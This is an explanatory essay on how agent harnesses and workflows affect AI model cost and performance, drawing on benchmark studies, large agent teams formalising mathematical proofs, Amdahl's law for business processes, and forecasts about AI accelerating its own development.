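*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and published costs for eight of the models. The 274 general tasks are office and software jobs, such as cleaning sales data or updating a register. Programs check the files the agent leaves behind. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.15 and $0.50.

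| Model and harness | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Average score | Tasks fully completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Goose | 9.4 | 76,200 | $0.275 | 71.5 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 10.7 | 149,800 | $0.319 | 73.1 | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot | 38.5 | 806,200 | $0.948 | 66.5 | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Goose | 13.2 | 404,400 | $0.058 | 69.9 | 33.6% |
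| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Codex | 15.7 | 447,000 | $0.020 | 68.3 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenClaw | 9.1 | 71,800 | $0.010 | 67.8 | 26.3% |

In the Goose harness, GLM-5.3-Flash used more than five times as many tokens as Sol but cost about a fifth as much. It would have needed about 25 times as many tokens as Sol to cost the same. It also completed 12 more tasks than Sol. Each combination ran only once, though, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

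The expensive model can still be worth paying for. In the OpenClaw harness, Sol completed 4.7 percentage points more tasks than Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in the test, for an extra 31 cents per task. That is about $6.50 per additional completed task, which is good value if a person would otherwise spend half an hour finishing it. Even the best of the 70 combinations completed only 36% of the tasks, so for many users the cost of people's time will matter more than the cost of tokens.

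Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, counters in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that a bigger model may reach an equally good answer in so few tokens that it costs less than a small one. This can happen, but *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that it usually didn't. The frontier models it compared used fewer tokens at every level of difficulty but still cost two to three times as much per attempt as the others.

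Strong models don't always use few tokens, either. On the professional tasks in *MKA* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 used 40 million tokens per task and cost $35.28, while Gemini 4 Carbon used 7 million and cost $5.63. Their scores differed by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Moskovitz's argument is strongest for tasks that a cheap model can't do at all, because extra calls to that model are wasted.

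### From a prompt to a trained habit

Step-by-step reasoning is the best example of a technique that moved from the workflow into the model. At first, a user or a software template prompted the model to work through the problem before answering, without changing the model's parameters. Davidson and colleagues note that the prompt usually helped bigger models more.

OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length without being told to. DeepSeek announced a reasoning model in November 2024, and Google followed in December. Within months, a trick users had been adding to their prompts became a standard part of training. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation, and suggest that developers could do the same with other prompting tricks, such as having the model read the question twice.

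A model trained to reason no longer needs to be told to, but the reasoning still takes extra computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on as with it off. Epoch AI roughly estimates that about half of the compute-equivalent gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking.

DeepMind's Go programs are an older example. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo Zero did both with a single network, learned without human games, and beat AlphaGo 100 to 0. It still searched through possible future moves during play, so the single network replaced only part of the earlier system.

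People who expect models to absorb workflows often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that methods built on human knowledge of a problem eventually lose to them. Schiestle and Imbrie object to reading this as "scale is all you need", since someone still has to invent the general methods. Sutton's argument also applies more to a fixed list of steps that a developer wrote for one kind of task than to generating many solutions and testing them, which is a general method that uses computation, even though it happens outside the model.

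Anthropic's coding agents show how quickly hand-written steps can become outdated. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its input limit, so engineers added resets that cleared the input. Opus 4.5 had less of this problem and could work in one continuous session, according to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*. With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped dividing the work into sprints. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) now describes part of the job as deciding what to take out.

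### Why absorption takes compute

A model can't always learn to work without its harness, even with plenty of examples to copy. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this on competition maths with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Their harness called the model 85 times to propose solutions and combine them into better ones, and got 43.6% of the answers right. They then trained the same model on records of this process to do everything in a single pass. Its accuracy levelled off at about 36%, though a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way closed the gap.

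The theoretical explanation uses a map of one-way streets, where the task is to find out whether any route leads from one junction to another. With a harness, the model only has to check whether a street connects two given junctions, which is trivial. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, uses the model to find the streets leading out of them, and repeats this until it finds the destination or has nowhere left to go. To answer in a single pass, the model would have to follow the whole route internally. Routes get longer as the map grows, but a model's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take in one pass.

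Gai and colleagues prove that no such model can solve every map, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The proof still holds if the model writes some reasoning first, as long as the length of that reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. It doesn't rule out that a model that reasons for much longer could make the workflow unnecessary. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, a model with a long enough chain of reasoning matched and then beat a harness built around a model with a shorter one.

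So a stronger model can take over a harness's work, but only with more parameters or more reasoning. The third view therefore depends partly on scaling. If models stopped improving, developers would have to keep many of the workflows they now expect to drop.

### Do better models gain less from a harness?

If workflows only make up for models' weaknesses, they should help less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running each of ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that lets the model type commands, and OpenCode, a full product with many more tools.

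On bug repair, elaborate harnesses helped stronger models less. OpenCode beat the minimal harness by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.7 with the strongest. Public results for Claude show the same trend. OpenHands, another elaborate harness, added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 to Claude 4 Sonnet's. The newer model left fewer failures to fix, but that explains only part of the drop, because the net gain also fell as a share of remaining failures, from 29% to 16%.

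The opposite happened on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These results could be consistent if harnesses help models of intermediate ability most, because weak models can't use the extra tools properly and very strong ones no longer need them. The DeepSeek models showed this pattern on bug repair, where OpenCode did little for the weakest model, helped the intermediate ones more, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest. Writing whole programs is harder, so the best models may only now be good enough to benefit from a harness. If so, the advantage on ProgramBench will eventually shrink too, and harnesses will remain useful mainly for tasks that models have only just become able to do. Hu and colleagues suggest that the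 results may also differ because developers trained their models specifically on bug repair.

The team also built a modular harness to see which parts helped on ProgramBench. For Qwen3.7-Max, tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points, and subagents with jobs such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's added 5.9. Shortening the agent's history to save tokens lowered the score by 4.9 points. Much of the benefit came from better exploration. In one task, the agent's version passed 25% of the tests after 133 trials of the original program in the minimal harness, but 68% after only 43 trials in the modular one. In another task, the minimal agent tried the original program only three times before it started writing, and exploring the program more thoroughly helped.

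Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results went against it. The study ran five models in three harnesses on general research tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses, more than either of the smaller Claude models' did. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

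However, Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, as did Hu and colleagues. Two of the three harnesses in Starace's study had a separate planning step, which may have supplied planning that the models could normally do for themselves. The simplest harness in that study also used a different web tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. I therefore treat the growing gaps in both studies as weak evidence about these models as people normally use them.

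Other tests support the view that strong models depend less on the harness, at least for average results. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and found that neither commercial harness clearly beat METR's own simpler ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three frontier models in three harnesses on AI research tasks. The best result of three attempts hardly changed with the harness, but the average did, so a good harness may mainly make a strong model more consistent.

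Consistency matters a lot when a job has to be completely right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score varied little in *Harness-Bench*, but the share of tasks it fully completed ranged from 23% to 32%. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best harness for Claude and GPT changed from one benchmark to another, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

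Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more, partly because they compare different sets of models. Gundlach and colleagues found that harnesses explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than models did. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), changing the model mattered more on every kind of medical task across all five models. Among the three main models alone, the harness mattered more on memory tasks. If the models in a test are about equally good, the harness will account for more of the differences in results.

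Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to stay important and to favour the largest companies. Anthropic can train Claude inside its own Claude Code harness and adjust each to suit the other, which outsiders can't easily copy. The researchers present this as speculation, and they can't tell from their data whether it is already happening.

### What stays outside the model

A better model can't supply information it has never received, such as the dishwasher receipt or the latest news, but developers can build search into the model. Schiestle and Imbrie describe a system called OneGen, which uses one model both to find documents and to write the answer, while the documents remain in a separate store. Keeping them there lets a company correct or delete a document, or restrict who can see it, without retraining the model.

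Permissions stay outside the model because they concern authority rather than ability. A company can train an agent to ask before it sends a payment, but an agent without the password can't send one even if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. In many older systems, the agent's code ran in the same environment as the user's credentials. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a newer design that runs the harness separately from the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs.

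The same design keeps the session in an append-only log, where the system can add entries but can't change old ones. Even if a model writes an excellent summary of its own work, an auditor needs a record that the model didn't write to check whether the summary is true.

Outside checks are useful for a similar reason. Many of the remaining failures in *Finding the Right Fit* happened at the end, when the agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. In one *Harness-Bench* task, an agent overlooked a valid declaration from a participant, recorded it as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It then checked its files and found nothing wrong, because they agreed with one another. Only a comparison with the original attachments could have exposed the mistake.

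Better models will still change how much checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, a checker more than doubled the success rate of a model that got 5% of steps wrong. If the model gets only 0.1% wrong, the same checker cuts the share of failed jobs from 2% to 0.4%. That may not justify the cost of checking a restaurant booking, but it probably does for a bank transfer.

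## What are integrated workflows expected to add?

People expect workflows to add the most in research, business and AI development. So far the gains have been largest where a program can check the results, as in mathematics. Elsewhere, AI has sped up some steps of a job much more than others, and the slow steps now limit how fast the whole job gets done.

### Teams of agents in mathematics

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the agents had to formalise a known proof, which means rewriting it so that a program can check every step. They used Lean, a programming language designed for this. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years, because a formal proof has to spell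 out everything that human readers take for granted. According to Anthropic, the agents took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), Peng's lab at Columbia, describes the key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. The tree records which theorems depend on which, so agents can choose what to prove next without remembering the whole project. Each theorem also has a plain-language description, which helps agents find and reuse it. This is good evidence that a workflow can determine whether a model succeeds at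 all, although other things may have changed between the attempts.

People contributed little mathematics during the run. Peng set the goal and occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, such as a theorem by Barry Mazur. The agents also had a simplified version of Wiles's proof to follow.

In a second run, 1,000 agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One agent led the other 999. In the first ten minutes, it set up five tables in an ordinary database for plans, tasks, notes and finished work. It then assigned the other agents to 60 statements in groups of 16 or 17.

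After 27 minutes they had proved three of the 60. The lead agent postponed 47 that the helpers thought too hard and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. The hardest of the 60 was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being proved. About 750 helpers broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it after 28.4 hours.

The newer model built its own simple replacement for a platform that the earlier agents couldn't manage without, as we would expect if stronger models absorb workflows. But it also had more help with the mathematics. Anthropic gave the agents the 59 intermediate results to aim for, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas (minor results) from the earlier work. Nobody can say how much of the ninefold increase in speed came from the newer model, the larger team or the better outline.

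The first run produced about six billion output tokens and the second about a third as many. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* prices Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output would cost about $240,000 for the first run and $80,000 for the second, not counting the text the agents read.

The start-up Axiom Math used agents to formalise the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,654 pages that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. The result is about 16 million lines of computer-checked code, more than in the first Fermat proof.

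Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's staff gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks. At first, an in-house Lean expert also taught the agents what good work looks like.

#### Why automatic checking helps

Without a checker, agents that got 99.99% of their theorems right would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 29,500 right. Lean rejects wrong proofs, so an agent that makes a mistake loses only the time needed to write another proof. Agents can also build on each other's theorems without reading the proofs, so a large team needs fewer messages and mistakes don't spread.

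Lean can't check whether a statement means what mathematicians intend. This was easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem because a program could compare the agents' statement with the one in Lean's main library. It is harder for a large reference work because its many definitions have to be compatible.

Some software is almost as easy to check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux, which is a demanding test. Later, more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a prototype operating system. In 2025, Anthropic still considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents, but that view is probably out of date for software with good tests.

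Kevin Buzzard, who started a multi-year effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London, expects automatic formalisation to find errors in published mathematics, reduce referees' work and check proofs written by AI, but he gives no date. He also says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the Fermat result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*. The agents verified a theorem that mathematicians already believed, so their speed is a poor guide to how fast teams of agents will make discoveries.

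### Discoveries that need experiments

In the experimental sciences, no program can check a result as Lean checks a proof. An agent can suggest what an enzyme might do, but someone still has to test the idea in a laboratory. If AI speeds up only the stages before testing, untested ideas pile up, and they help only if scientists can tell which are promising.

A poll of life-science professionals fits this pattern. According to R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI's value in the wet lab*, only 1% saw value from AI in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material, while 54% said that teams preparing regulatory documents benefited most. The organisers polled people at a conference, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Laboratories where robots run experiments could also speed up testing. R&D World mentions a project in which GPT-5 reportedly made one procedure,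 molecular cloning, 79 times more efficient.

### Productive workers and flat profits

Companies show a similar gap between individual steps and final results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their company's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The share of "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of profit to AI and call its effect significant, also stayed at about 6%.

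Between the two surveys, models improved greatly and the share of respondents whose companies were using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%. This was evidently not enough to make AI profitable for more companies within a year, although profits may take longer to appear.

Redesigning the work is more closely associated with gains. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with about a quarter of the others, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption surges, but companies still struggle to turn productivity gains into profits*. FM magazine's *Transformation-focused companies are outpacing others in AI* reports almost the same ratio from McKinsey's 2025 survey. The consultancy Accenture also found that companies were adopting AI faster than they were changing their processes, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this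 year is the gap between individual gains and enterprise impact*.

This evidence is only correlational. Well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at making money from AI, and a company that profits early can afford a bigger reorganisation. There were only about 100 high performers, and they judged both the redesign and the profit themselves. Someone who believes AI has transformed their company will probably report both. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of redesign.

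The comparison also doesn't account for which models the companies used, so it can't show that redesigning work helps more than buying a better model. A company could test this by giving all its offices the same model and randomly choosing which ones redesign their work.

Most respondents expect their companies to spend more on AI, although about 20% say operating costs already limit its use. High performers are 3.3 times as likely as others to intend to transform their businesses with AI within three years. In the 2026 survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to shrink their company's workforce over the next year, up from 32% in 2025. These expectations deserve some scepticism, because only about half as many respondents now report such cuts as predicted them a year earlier.

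### The steps that stay the same

Simple arithmetic gives a better reason than the surveys to expect redesign to matter. Suppose the dishwasher's manufacturer takes ten days to settle a warranty claim: six for staff to read documents and draft a reply, then four waiting for a manager's approval. If AI makes the reading and drafting ten times faster, that work takes 0.6 days, but the whole process still takes 4.6 days, which is only about 2.2 times faster. Even if the reading and drafting took no time, the four-day wait would remain, so the process could never be more than 2.5 times faster.

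The general formula is called Amdahl's law and comes from computing:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. The table shows the speed-up of the whole job.

| Share of the job that gets faster | Those steps 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
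| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A better model mainly increases s, while redesigning the work mainly increases p. If the manufacturer buys a model that reads and drafts 100 times faster instead of ten times faster, the speed-up rises only from 2.2 to 2.5. If it keeps the old model but lets an agent approve routine claims, so that nine of the ten days' work is done ten times faster, the speed-up is 5.3. A better model can also increase p if the company trusts it to approve claims that the old one couldn't handle.

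The law can help test bold forecasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that if AI development becomes largely automated, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For a hundredfold gain on existing work, the steps that AI doesn't speed up could make up at most 1% of that work, and for a thousandfold gain at most 0.1%. Few companies are likely to achieve either gain while people still have to approve, negotiate and test. But the law only covers work a company already does, and AI can also make new work worthwhile. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

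### AI that develops AI

Anthropic thinks AI systems may eventually design and train their own successors, a process it calls recursive self-improvement. It gives no date but warns that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It also thinks that in 2027 models could handle tasks that take a person weeks.

Anthropic's main evidence is how its own work has changed. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

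Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Agents also did well on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the percentage closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week, while a team of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

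Anthropic has weaker evidence that Claude can judge what to try next. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude models what to do next without showing them what followed. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, from November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are improving at this, but the results don't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

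Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As agents wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, so an automated reviewer now checks each change too. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In computer security, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and fixing them is now the slow part.

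Anthropic expects AI to do most of the development work while people continue to set the direction and judge the results. It acknowledges that progress could flatten if returns to scale diminish or compute and energy run short, but thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

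A simplified calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large, which leads to another r times as large as that, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is:

10% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10% / (1 − r)

The feedback sustains itself only if r is at least 1. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the original 10% grows to only between 11% and 12.5%. AI would still speed up its own development, but each round of improvement would be much smaller than the one before.

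Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could prove him wrong.

He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That may mean the feedback is stronger than he thought, but one doubling of the pace isn't runaway acceleration. The advances Pachocki expects as soon as 2027 wouldn't require runaway acceleration. If AI did start building its own successors, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on the available compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.
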